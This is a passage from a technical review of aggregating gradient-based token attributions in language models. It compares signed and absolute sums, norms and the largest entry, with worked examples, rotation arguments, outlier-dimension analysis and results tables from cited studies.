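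With gradient times input, the absolute sum gives the relevant token in this function a nonzero score, but it gives an irrelevant token in a linear function the same score. For 2x − 2y at the same point, gradient times input is again (2, −2) and the absolute sum is again 4, although the output is 0 with or without the token. With integrated gradients, the absolute sum is 3 for the relevant token and 4 for the irrelevant one, while the signed sums are 1 and 0.

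With integrated gradients, completeness forces a token's signed sum to equal the effect of removing it when the input is a single token. With several tokens, completeness fixes only the total of their signed sums, so a token's score can differ from the effect of removing that token alone. The method also needs a gradient at each of many points along the path. Where that takes too much computation, the absolute sum of gradient times input can serve as a first screen, provided that someone then removes the candidate tokens and checks how the output changes. The screen can still produce too many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues point out that inflated estimates slow down the checking, and on a fixed budget the real effects further down the list may go unchecked.

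Some methods deal with cancellation without discarding the signs. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes three of them: DeepLIFT RevealCancel, Deep Taylor and LRP-αβ. They split the change in output into a positive and a negative component, which add up to the whole change, and distribute each among the inputs separately. Reporting P and N for each token also separates positive from negative, but it works on finished attributions, so it cannot correct errors in the gradients used to compute them.

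### Words that count against a prediction

A score that ignores signs is unsuitable for some tasks, such as word alignment, which is finding the source word that a translated word corresponds to. Ding and colleagues aligned each target word with the source word that had the highest score. A source word that makes the target word less likely should never be chosen, but it can be if the score ignores signs.

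Ding and colleagues give the example of a German sentence containing "nur" ("only"), which the English reference translation leaves out. The mean absolute gradient gave "nur" a high score for several English words, including "should". The signed sum of gradient times input gave it a strongly negative score for "should". They blame the mean absolute gradient's "lack of polarity" for its worse alignments.

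Their error rates support the explanation for some models only. They compared the two scores with plain gradients and with SmoothGrad, a method that adds random noise to the embeddings, repeats the calculation (30 times in this case) and averages the results. For German to English, the alignment error rates, where lower is better, were as follows:

| Translation model | Plain gradient, signed / absolute | SmoothGrad, signed / absolute |
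|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 33.1 / 39.0 | 27.3 / 40.7 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 47.5 / 41.0 | 31.4 / 39.4 |
| Transformer | 77.7 / 51.1 | 36.4 / 36.4 |

The signed score was better throughout for the convolutional model used in the "nur" example. For the Transformer, it was much worse than the absolute score with plain gradients and no better with SmoothGrad, even though Ding and colleagues had tuned the amount of noise for the signed score on 30 of the test sentences. If the missing direction were the main problem, the absolute score should have done worse than the signed score after smoothing. The two scores also differ in more than their signs, since only the signed one multiplies the gradient by the embedding.

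Ding and Koehn later built a test that depends more explicitly on direction. A language model reads the start of a sentence and predicts the next word, which should be a verb that agrees with its subject. Nouns with the same grammatical number as the correct verb are called cues, and nouns with the other number are called attractors. In "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the next verb should be plural, so "companies" is the cue, and "U.S." and "Europe" are attractors. To keep out other influences, they replaced the model's final layer with one that predicts only "singular" or "plural".

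If the model predicts the correct grammatical number, an attribution method passes when the highest-scoring cue scores above the highest-scoring attractor. If the model predicts the wrong number, the attractor must score higher, because it is the likely source of the error. Ding and Koehn built the same test for pronouns, with nouns of matching and opposite gender.

When a model in this test predicts "plural", an attractor such as "Europe" is evidence for "singular" and should have a negative score. A norm cannot be negative, so an attractor with a strong effect against the prediction gets a high score, which may be higher than the cue's. If the output is the probability of a tag with two possible values, the two probabilities add up to 1, so swapping the tags reverses every sign in the gradient. As with Yin and Neubig's contrastive scores, this leaves any norm unchanged, so the same noun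 scores highest whichever tag one wants to explain.

The results on Winobias, a set of artificial sentences with one male and one female noun each, fit this account. With SmoothGrad on the Transformer, the norm passed 84 per cent of the cases where the model predicted a feminine pronoun, but only 33 per cent of those where it predicted a masculine one. Ties aside, this means the female noun also had the higher score in about two thirds of the masculine predictions. The signed score passed at least 99 per cent for both pronouns.

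The table gives the overall pass rates for two kinds of model. Penn Treebank (newspaper text) and Syneval (artificial sentences) test grammatical number. CoNLL (natural documents) and Winobias (artificial sentences) test gender. The signed score is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding.

| Model and test set | Plain gradient, signed | Plain gradient, norm | SmoothGrad, signed | SmoothGrad, norm |
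|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 0.551 | 0.604 | 0.842 | 0.592 |
| Transformer, Syneval | 0.723 | 0.671 | 0.895 | 0.654 |
| Transformer, CoNLL | 0.674 | 0.507 | 0.956 | 0.529 |
| Transformer, Winobias | 0.781 | 0.481 | 0.994 | 0.437 |
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 0.452 | 0.683 | 0.780 | 0.543 |
| LSTM, Syneval | 0.304 | 0.643 | 0.950 | 0.549 |
| LSTM, CoNLL | 0.288 | 0.459 | 0.799 | 0.394 |
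| LSTM, Winobias | 0.403 | 0.680 | 0.984 | 0.625 |

With SmoothGrad, the signed score did much better than the norm in every comparison. With plain gradients, the norm did slightly better for the Transformer on Penn Treebank and clearly better for the LSTM on all four sets. On Syneval, where each sentence has one cue and one attractor, guessing would pass half the cases, but the LSTM's signed score passed only 30 per cent, so its signs were wrong more often than right. This resembles the problem with 2x − y², where the error in a local gradient carried over into the signed sum. Signed integrated gradients passed 89 per cent on the same set, although Ding and Koehn didn't report a norm for that method.

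These results favour keeping the signs when the gradients are accurate enough to get the signs right. They don't isolate what the signs contribute, because the norm is again taken without multiplying by the embedding. The test also measures plausibility, meaning agreement with grammar, and a model may well rely on a noun that is grammatically irrelevant.

Ding and Koehn don't give a formula for the norm, which they call the "vector norm" scheme and credit to Li and colleagues. The 2019 translation paper, which both of them co-wrote, defines Li and colleagues' word score as the mean of the absolute gradients. That mean ranks tokens exactly as the L1 norm does, so the norm in the table is probably the L1 norm or equivalent to it. Ding and Koehn also treat the norm and the mean absolute gradient as the same scheme when they cite the translation paper as having shown that SmoothGrad doesn't help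 the norm. This fairly describes the convolutional results, but for the Transformer, smoothing cut the absolute score's error from 51.1 to 36.4 in German to English and helped in every other language direction too. The objection about direction would still apply if the norm in the table were the Euclidean one.

### Where the direction comes from in an attention model

Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient exactly for a small sentiment classifier, which makes it possible to see where a word's direction enters. The model has a single attention layer followed by a linear one, and a positive output means a positive review. Attention gives each token t a positive weight α_t. It then forms a weighted average v̄ of the tokens' value vectors v_t, which are linear functions of their embeddings, and the linear layer takes the dot product of v̄ with a weight vector w. The output is therefore

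$$f=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(w\cdot v_t)$$

and token t supports a positive verdict if w·v_t is positive. This is the version with one attention head. The full model averages several such heads.

Changing a token's embedding alters both its value vector and its attention weight, and the gradient has a term for each:

$$g(t)=\alpha_t\left[\,W_v^\top w+\frac{w\cdot(v_t-\bar v)}{\sqrt{m}}\,W_k^\top q\,\right]$$

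Here W_v is the matrix that turns embeddings into value vectors, W_k is the matrix that turns them into key vectors, q is the query vector that attention compares with the keys, and m is the length of the keys.

The W_v term depends on the token only through its attention weight. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.3, but w·v_t is 3 for one and −3 for the other, this term is the same vector for both, although the first supports a positive verdict and the second opposes it. No way of combining the vector's entries could therefore distinguish the two tokens. The W_k term does differ between them because it contains the factor w·(v_t − v̄), which is positive if the token's value is above the average and negative if it is below. The size of this factor affects the absolute sum, but its sign cannot be recovered from that sum.

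Multiplying by the embedding brings the direction back:

$$x(t)\cdot g(t)=\alpha_t\left[\,w\cdot v_t+\frac{w\cdot(v_t-\bar v)}{\sqrt{m}}\,(k_t\cdot q)\,\right]$$

where k_t is the token's key. The term α_t(w·v_t) is exactly the token's own term in the output. For the two tokens in the example, it is 0.9 and −0.9. The other term is a correction for the change in attention, and it can be large enough to reverse the sign of the total, so even here the signed score is not simply the token's contribution. Lopardo and colleagues' formula holds for one layer without skip connections or further nonlinear steps, and they caution that it may not carry over directly to deeper models.

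They also applied seven scores to the same review: the mean and maximum of the attention weights, the mean, L1 norm and Euclidean norm of the gradient, gradient times input, and LIME. LIME removes words at random many times and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. All seven gave a high score to "questionable", but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative.

Surprisingly, the mean of the gradient did not mark "questionable" as a word that counts against the review, even though it keeps its signs and could have been negative. This is probably because, in the formula, averaging the raw gradient means averaging the entries of W_v^⊤w and W_k^⊤q, and the signs of those averages have no fixed relation to whether the word is favourable. They describe what happens if every entry of the embedding rises by the same amount, which is a different change from adding or removing the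 word.

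## How the result depends on the choice of coordinates

The sum of absolute values depends on the choice of axes because it adds the size of each coordinate separately. Rotating the axes can change this sum even though it leaves the embedding's Euclidean length the same. If the axes are arbitrary, part of a token's score comes from the choice of axes and has nothing to do with what the model computes.

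One can measure how much the scores depend on the choice of coordinates by rotating the embedding space and the weights together, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged, and then recomputing the scores.

### Rotating the four-token model

A rotation multiplies every vector by a matrix Q whose transpose is its inverse, which preserves all lengths and dot products. (Mirror images also meet this definition, but they make no difference here.) For the four-token model, a convenient choice is the 4×4 Hadamard matrix divided by 2:

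$$Q=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation changes the weights from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 0, 0, 0) and token A from (3, −3, 2, −2) to (0, 5, 0, 1). The output is still 3.5, because it is the dot product of the weights with the summed embeddings, and rotating both leaves their dot product unchanged. The original and rotated models would also give the same output for any other input.

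| Token | Rotated embedding | Gradient times input after rotation | Absolute sum, before / after | Signed sum, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 5, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 10 / 0 | 0 |
| B | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 / 4 | 4 |
| C | (−2, 0, 0, 0) | (−4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 / 4 | −4 |
| D | (1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75) | (3.5, 0, 0, 0) | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.5 |

Token A drops from first place to last. In the new coordinates, the model's output depends only on the first entry of each embedding. A's first entry is zero, so A no longer has positive and negative terms that cancel. Every signed sum stays the same.

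The absolute sum of the raw gradient also changes, from 4 to 2 for every token. This sum measures the worst case when each entry may move by up to ε. Those movements fill a cube with edges parallel to the axes, so rotating the axes rotates the cube. The Euclidean norm of the raw gradient measures the worst case over a ball, which rotation leaves unchanged, so the norm stays at 2.

### The range over all rotations

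Let g be the gradient for one token and e its embedding. Rotating the embedding to Qe while keeping the output fixed rotates the gradient to Qg, so the absolute sum of gradient times input becomes

$$S(Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\bigl|(Qg)_k\,(Qe)_k\bigr|$$

A sum of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the sum, and here the plain sum is the dot product, which rotation preserves. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality supplies an upper limit. Together they give

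$$|g\cdot e|\ \le\ S(Q)\ \le\ \|g\|\,\|e\|$$

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length.

The sum reaches its lower limit when one axis points along the gradient. The rotated gradient then has only one nonzero entry, so only one product is nonzero, and it equals the dot product. In the four-token model, the Hadamard rotation aligned an axis with the gradient.

To reach the upper limit, scale g and e to length 1 and point one axis along their sum and another along their difference. These two directions are the bisectors of the angles between the lines along g and e, and they are perpendicular to each other. If θ is the angle between g and e, the only two nonzero products are

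$$\|g\|\,\|e\|\cos^2\tfrac{\theta}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\|g\|\,\|e\|\sin^2\tfrac{\theta}{2}$$

The sum of the absolute values of the coordinate-wise products of the gradient g and the embedding e depends on the direction of the axes. If one axis points along e, only one product can be nonzero, and the sum is |g·e|. If one axis instead bisects the angle θ between g and e, and a second lies in the same plane, the products on those axes are ‖g‖‖e‖cos²(θ/2) and −‖g‖‖e‖sin²(θ/2), and the rest are zero. Their absolute values add up to ‖g‖‖e‖, because the squared cosine and sine add up to 1. With their signs, they still add up to the dot product, ‖g‖‖e‖cos θ. Rotating the axes gradually from the first position to the second produces every sum of absolute values between |g·e| and ‖g‖‖e‖.

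For token D, the gradient has length 2, the embedding has length 3.5 and their dot product is 3.5, so its score can range from 3.5 to 7, depending on the axes. The angle between the two vectors is 60 degrees, and in the bisector coordinates the two products are 5.25 and −1.75, which give the maximum score of 7. The embeddings of B and C are parallel to the gradient, so both tokens score 4 in every coordinate system, and D can rank below or above them. Token A can score anything from 0 to 10.2, so its original score of 10 is close to the maximum.

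In a real model the range is usually much wider. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.03, so the upper limit is around 35 times the lower one. Most rotations give a value far from both limits. The entries of a randomly rotated vector behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, and for a nearly perpendicular pair the absolute sum is about 2/π, or 64 per cent, of ‖g‖‖e‖. With 768 dimensions it seldom differs from that by more than a tenth. If a model's own axes were no better than random ones, ranking tokens by absolute sum would therefore be almost the same as ranking them by ‖g‖‖e‖, and the individual dimensions would add little except noise.

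To check whether the token ranking depends on the choice of coordinates, anyone who has stored g and e for each token can multiply both by each of a few random rotations, recompute the absolute sums and compare the rankings. This doesn't require running the model again.

### Rescaling and shifting the axes

We can also rescale the axes instead of rotating them. Suppose we divide the first entry of every embedding by 100 and multiply the first weight by 100. The four-token model still computes the same function, but its raw gradient becomes (100, 1, 1, 1), and the sum of absolute values rises from 4 to 103. The products of gradient and embedding stay the same because the two factors of 100 cancel in the first dimension.

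*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) formally requires that an attribution not depend on the units of the inputs, such as whether a model receives temperature in degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit. Engineers rescale language models in a similar way. SmoothQuant, a method for running models at low precision, divides troublesome activations by constants and multiplies the corresponding weights by the same constants. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as an algebraically equivalent rescaling.

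Rotation and rescaling thus affect different scores:

| Score | Under rotation | Under rescaling of single dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute sum of the raw gradient | changes | changes |
| Euclidean norm of the raw gradient | stays the same | changes |
| Absolute sum of gradient times input | changes | stays the same |
| Euclidean norm of gradient times input | changes | stays the same |
| Signed sum of gradient times input | stays the same | stays the same |

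The Euclidean norm of gradient times input also depends on the choice of coordinates, even though rotation preserves the length of a vector. The norm measures the entry-by-entry product of the gradient and the input, and rotating both before multiplying generally gives a different vector from rotating their product. In the example, rotation lowers this norm from 5.10 to 0 for token A and raises it from 2 to 4 for token B.

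The signed sum stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. If R transforms the embeddings, the inverse transpose of R transforms the gradients, and their dot product is unchanged. Shifting the origin, however, can change the sum. Adding (1, 1, 1, 1) to every embedding in the four-token model and subtracting 16 from the output preserves the function but raises A's signed sum from 0 to 4. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shifted images of handwritten digits and compensated for the shift inside the network. This made gradient times input, and integrated gradients with fixed baselines, display a cat as the explanation for a digit. Integrated gradients avoid the problem if the baseline shifts along with the input.

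### Rotating a whole language model

One can rotate the input embeddings of any model by rotating the embedding table and adding a step that rotates the vectors back, but the model then still computes in its original coordinates. Many Transformers do not need this extra step, because the rotation can be carried through the entire network, so that the model computes in the rotated coordinates.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in models that normalise with RMSNorm, the embeddings can be rotated without changing the predictions, given matching changes to the other weights. Rotating the embedding table rotates the start of the residual stream, the running vector for each token, which starts as the token's embedding and has each layer's output added to it. RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, which rotation preserves, so the normalised vector is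 simply rotated too. Each layer's input matrices are adjusted to reverse the rotation, so the attention and feed-forward computations receive the same numbers as before. The output matrices are adjusted to rotate the results to match the stream, and the final layer undoes the rotation before the model predicts a token.

Many normalisation layers also multiply each dimension by a learned scale. This scaling depends on the axes, so one moves the scales into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating the coordinates. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. SliceGPT moves the subtraction into the weights too, and after that any rotation leaves the model's output unchanged.

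SliceGPT compresses a model by rotating each layer's vectors onto their principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and deleting the minor ones. Removing a quarter of the dimensions kept 99 per cent of the average benchmark performance of OPT 66B and 96 per cent of that of Llama-2 70B, without further training. The researchers had planned to compare this with deleting the rows or columns of the weight matrices that had the smallest norms in the original coordinates. They dropped the comparison because the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from single or double digits into the thousands after only a few deletions. Those norms measure the size of weights, not attributions, but the failure is a reason to be cautious about inferring importance from magnitudes along the original axes.

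Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, calls for a different rotation because a few very large entries force a coarse scale on all the others. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the stream using a Hadamard matrix with random signs, which spreads each large entry over all dimensions. This removes the outliers without changing the output. With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama-2 70B lost at most 0.47 points of perplexity and kept 99 per cent of its benchmark performance. *SpinQuant* (2024) combines learned rotations with Hadamard matrices. At the same precision, this gave a 70-billion-parameter model an average score of 71.0, against 35.5 for GPTQ, a standard method that doesn't rotate. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) looks for the rotation that makes the weights easiest to compress.

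In *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), the user's computer multiplies the embeddings by a secret rotation to hide the user's text, then sends them to a server whose weights have been adjusted to match. If the user and the server each computed absolute sums of gradient times input for the same prompt, their scores would differ, even though their models' outputs would be identical and their signed sums would agree.

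### Whether trained models prefer their own axes

Even if a model can be rotated, its axes may not be arbitrary. Training might have aligned them with something meaningful, in which case rotating them would lose that information. Interpretability researchers call such axes a privileged basis, and the absolute sum is much easier to defend if the embedding space has one.

In some networks, the architecture guarantees that the choice of coordinates matters. A feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons changes the computation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) applied a random rotation inside image classifiers and found that retraining could not undo it and that accuracy fell significantly. The residual stream has no nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. In *Contravariance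 Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that, for an idealised class of networks, mixing all the stream's coordinates can still give an equivalent network.

In trained models, the standard axes nevertheless differ from arbitrary ones. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. A typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions with unusually large values. On arbitrary axes, the entries of a vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher on the model's standard axes, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

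They then looked for the cause of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that ignores the axes did not remove them. Rotating the trained model barely affected its loss, which ruled out rounding errors in the forward pass. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers performed as well as the original. Of the remaining possible causes, they mainly suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it adjusts the step size separately for every weight, so its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored.

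Later experiments support the suspicion that Adam causes the privileged basis. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model with plain gradient descent and found no privileged basis. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its running averages in rotated coordinates, which effectively eliminated the outliers. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with an optimiser other than Adam and avoided the usual outliers.

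Adam can't be the only cause, though. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that changing only the architecture, while still using Adam, made activations much smaller. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with 160 and 290 million parameters formed the same kind of outlier again in a separate channel reserved for their answer, which suggests that the outliers do something useful. How much an axis means still depends partly on how the model was trained, so absolute sums may be better founded for some models than for others.

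Outliers occur in only a few dimensions. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the others most directly in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, which compared 12 models from six families. They matched each dimension of one model with the most similar dimension of another, measured the correlation on new sentences, and repeated the procedure after random rotations. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. The difference is small, but the correlation was higher with the original axes in all 12 pairs. Results were similar for linguistic properties such as grammaticality or the pleasantness of a word, with the original axes ahead of random ones by 0.018 to 0.054 on average.

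The researchers also searched for the best rotation, and the one they found beat the original axes in every model on every comparison. A single rotation also worked for all 16 linguistic tasks, with average correlations between 0.58 and 0.78. They call the original axes "partially canonical".

The original axes carry some information that random axes don't, but this is only a weak defence of the absolute sum. Other axes would serve much better if the aim is to add up contributions from meaningful units. The averages also leave out the embedding layer, where most token attributions are computed. In the Pythia models, the original axes' advantage over random axes was close to zero before training and grew to only about 0.014, so training seems to create most of it.

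Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found even more freedom in the choice of basis in 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2. Two models that differed only in their random seed represented concepts in coordinate frames about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated frames. When Oskin drew a random basis before training and trained the middle layers to adopt it, they did so without any loss of quality.

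### How a few large dimensions affect the sum

A token can have a high absolute sum almost entirely because of outlier dimensions. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes entries hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at a single token position and nearly the same whatever the text. For example, if a token has 4,096 dimensions and every embedding and gradient entry has an absolute value of 1, the absolute sum of gradient times input is 4,096. Changing one embedding entry to 1,000 raises the sum to 5,095, and that dimension then supplies about a fifth of it.

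Spreading the outlier across dimensions with a random rotation makes the imbalance worse. After the rotation, each absolute sum is about 64 per cent of the product of the two lengths, or roughly 2,600 for the ordinary token and 41,000 for the outlier token. This raises the outlier token's score from 1.24 times the ordinary token's to about 16 times. QuaRot's rotations solve the storage problem caused by large entries, but they don't stop those entries from dominating an absolute sum. The gap may be smaller in a real model, because normalisation tends to give longer vectors smaller gradients.

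The risk is greatest for attributions computed inside the network. Massive activations typically arise in early feed-forward layers, after the embedding lookup, so computing scores at the input doesn't involve multiplying by them directly. Before taking an absolute sum at a later layer, it makes sense to check how much of each token's total comes from its few largest dimensions.

### Preferred axes that don't stand for anything

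Even a strongly preferred axis may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. *BERT Busters* (2021) found a handful of outlier dimensions in six models of the BERT family. Disabling them changed less than 0.0001 per cent of the parameters but significantly damaged performance. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the size of a token's outlier entries correlates strongly with how often the token occurred in training. An absolute sum that depends heavily on such a dimension may therefore rank tokens partly by how common they are.

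De Varda and colleagues make the same distinction for ordinary dimensions. They test whether an axis carries more information about some property than a random direction does, but an axis can pass this test and still respond to several unrelated properties. If one dimension responds to both sentiment and grammatical number, for instance, their effects can cancel within that dimension before the absolute value is taken, and the absolute sum only prevents cancellation between dimensions.

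## Comparison with the signed sum, the mean, the Euclidean norm and the largest entry

### What each aggregation measures

For the raw gradient, the absolute sum, the Euclidean norm and the largest absolute entry all measure how far a small change to the embedding can move the output. They differ in what counts as small. Take the gradient (2, −1, 0.5, 0) again, with a limit of 0.1:

- If each entry may move by up to 0.1, the output can rise by 0.35, which is 0.1 times the absolute sum.
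- If the embedding may move a distance of up to 0.1 in any direction, the output can rise by about 0.23, which is 0.1 times the Euclidean norm. The best direction is that of the gradient itself.
- If the movements of all the entries may add up to at most 0.1, the output can rise by 0.2, which is 0.1 times the largest absolute entry. The best choice is to spend the whole allowance on the first entry.

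The Euclidean norm is a suitable general measure of sensitivity when there is no reason to treat the axes as special. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses it to defend against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker has trained a model to react to. The defence scores each token by the Euclidean norm of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.

The signed sum of the raw gradient measures how fast the output changes if every entry of the embedding rises by the same amount. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding entry by entry before summing gives their dot product, which is the first-order estimate of the token's net contribution.

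The plain sum and the dot product can have opposite signs. With the gradient (1, 2) and the embedding (−1, −1), the plain sum is 3 and the dot product is −3. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, found such differences in networks they had trained to recognise sepsis in synthetic medical notes. They labelled a note "septic" only if it mentioned at least two signs of inflammation and an infection that was not negated. One note contained "negative for infection", and the network correctly classified it as non-septic. For that classification, the dot product gave positive scores to "negative" and "infection" and negative scores to "altered mental status" and "hyperglycemia", two of the signs of inflammation, as the labelling rule implies. The plain sum often gave the same words the opposite sign.

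The mean is the signed sum divided by the number of dimensions, d, so both give the same ranking of the tokens in a text. The division matters only when comparing scores from models with different numbers of dimensions.

The Euclidean norm of gradient times input is harder to interpret. In *AdapLeR*, Modarressi, Mohebbi and Pilehvar (2022) call the norm of the raw gradient "sensitivity" and gradient times input "saliency". They prefer saliency because it also takes the direction of the embedding into account. But their token score is the Euclidean norm of the products, which discards the products' signs. This norm is proportional to the largest first-order change in the output when each entry may change by a fraction of its own size and the squares of those fractions have a fixed total.

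The largest absolute product is the strongest contribution of any single dimension. It ignores all the others, which leaves out much more with 768 dimensions than with the three channels of a colour pixel. It is also less stable than the absolute sum or the Euclidean norm. If a token's 768 attributions were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest would typically be about 3.4 standard deviations in size and would vary by about 10 per cent from one set of draws to the next, compared with less than 3 per cent for the absolute sum and the norm.

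### When the absolute sum and the Euclidean norm agree

For any list of d attributions, the absolute sum lies between the Euclidean norm and √d times the Euclidean norm:

$$\|a\|_2\ \le\ \|a\|_1\ \le\ \sqrt{d}\,\|a\|_2$$

The absolute sum is at least as large as the Euclidean norm, because its square equals the sum of the squared entries plus products of different entries' absolute values, which cannot be negative. The two scores are equal when at most one entry is nonzero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute sum is at most √d times the Euclidean norm, where d is the number of embedding dimensions. It reaches this limit when all the entries have the same absolute value.

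Tokens B and D from the four-token model are at opposite ends of this range. B's attributions are (1, 1, 1, 1), so its absolute sum of 4 is twice its Euclidean norm of 2, the largest ratio possible in four dimensions. D's attributions are (3.5, 0, 0, 0), so both scores are 3.5. B therefore ranks above D by absolute sum but below it by Euclidean norm.

Long vectors of attributions usually leave less room for disagreement. If the entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is σ√(2/π) and the Euclidean norm is close to σ√d. The ratio is then

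$$\frac{\|a\|_1}{\|a\|_2}\approx\frac{d\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}$$

If a token's embedding entries are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the ratio of their absolute sum to their Euclidean norm is about 22 for 768 dimensions and 51 for 4,096. At 768 dimensions, the ratio varies by only about 1 per cent between tokens, so the two measures can rank two tokens in opposite orders only if their scores are nearly tied.

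The standard deviation σ cancels out of the ratio of the sum of absolute values to the Euclidean norm, so the two measures can rank tokens the same way even when some tokens have much larger attributions than others. The rankings can also match when the entries aren't normally distributed. In gradient times input, each attribution is a product of two numbers, and products of independent normal draws have more extreme values than single draws. This lowers the ratio to about 18 for 768 dimensions and 41 for 4,096, but the rankings still match if the ratio falls equally for every token.

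The absolute sum and the Euclidean norm rank tokens differently when some tokens have much sparser attributions than others. Suppose two tokens have the same absolute sum, but one has nonzero entries in all 768 dimensions and the other in only 77. If the nonzero entries are normally distributed in both cases, the sparse token's Euclidean norm is about 3.2 times as large. A few outlier dimensions also raise the Euclidean norm relative to the absolute sum.

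Squaring the ratio of the absolute sum to the Euclidean norm gives a rough count of the dimensions that matter. The count is 4 for B and 1 for D, and it equals n when n entries have the same absolute value and the rest are zero. If it hardly varies across tokens, the choice between the two norms makes little difference to the ranking. This fits Zaman and Belinkov's finding that averaging Captum's absolute derivatives gave almost the same results as taking their Euclidean norm.

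### Noise in long vectors

The same normal distribution shows how easily an absolute sum can be large for no reason. Suppose that a token has no real effect and that its d attributions are independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Their signed sum is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ√d, so its expected size is σ√d·√(2/π). The expected absolute sum is dσ√(2/π). Dividing one by the other gives

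$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\sum_k a_k\bigr|}{\mathbb{E}\,\sum_k|a_k|}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

The typical signed sum is therefore 1/28 of the absolute sum with 768 dimensions and 1/64 with 4,096. (The equal-sized attributions with random signs in the earlier example gave about 1/35 for 768 dimensions, because normal draws include some large values that are harder to cancel.)

If a token's attributions across 4,096 dimensions are pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, their absolute sum is about 32.7, while their signed sum is typically about 0.5 in magnitude. Suppose the token also has a real effect, which adds the same small amount to every attribution and raises the expected signed sum to 1.92. Noise alone would rarely produce a signed sum that large, because it is three standard deviations from zero. The expected absolute sum rises by only 0.04, about a tenth of its own random variation,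 so a ranking by absolute sum would hardly distinguish this token from one with no effect.

A small signed sum can be misleading too, because it may be the difference between two large totals. Suppose the positive attributions add up to 16.6 and the negative ones to −16.1, leaving 0.5. If the method overestimates every positive attribution by 5 per cent, the signed sum rises to 1.33. If it underestimates them by 5 per cent, the signed sum falls to −0.33, which has the wrong sign. The absolute sum changes by only 2.5 per cent in either case. The problem arises when errors affect many dimensions in the same direction. Independent errors of 5 per cent in each attribution would largely cancel, typically shifting the signed sum by only about 0.03.

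Dividing the signed sum by the Euclidean norm gives a rough measure of how far the sum lies from what chance would produce. Under independent noise, the norm is close to σ√d, the standard deviation of the signed sum. The ratio is about 3 in the example with a real effect. Real dimensions are seldom independent, so this is not a formal test.

Averaging over repeated calculations also helps, provided that the signed entries are averaged before taking absolute values. Noise in the signed entries shrinks as more independent repetitions are averaged, whereas averaging the sums of absolute values leaves a large positive contribution from noise. Modarressi and colleagues averaged their saliency scores over the three best training checkpoints to reduce inconsistencies. Because their scores are Euclidean norms, averaging makes them steadier but doesn't remove the contribution from noise.

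### Properties side by side

The table compares the five aggregations. Its columns on completeness and on different values of d refer to attributions already multiplied by the input or by the input's difference from a baseline.

| Aggregation | Keeps the sign | Satisfies completeness | Survives rotation, raw gradient | Survives rotation, gradient times input | Comparable across models of different d |
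|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute sum | no | no | no | no | no, tends to grow with d |
| Signed sum | yes | yes, if the attributions do | no | yes | yes, if the outputs have the same units |
| Mean | yes | no, the total is d times too small | no | yes | no, shrinks as d grows |
| Euclidean norm | no | no | yes | no | only if the dimensions behave like independent noise |
| Largest absolute entry | no | no | no | no | no, tends to shrink as d grows |

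A net contribution of 2 logits means the same in a model with 768 dimensions as in one with 4,096, but the mean divides it by d, giving 0.0026 in the first model and 0.0005 in the second. The absolute sum instead overstates contributions in wider models, because they have more terms that can cancel. If the attributions behave like noise and the typical signed sum stays the same, going from 768 to 4,096 dimensions makes the absolute sum 2.3 times as large.

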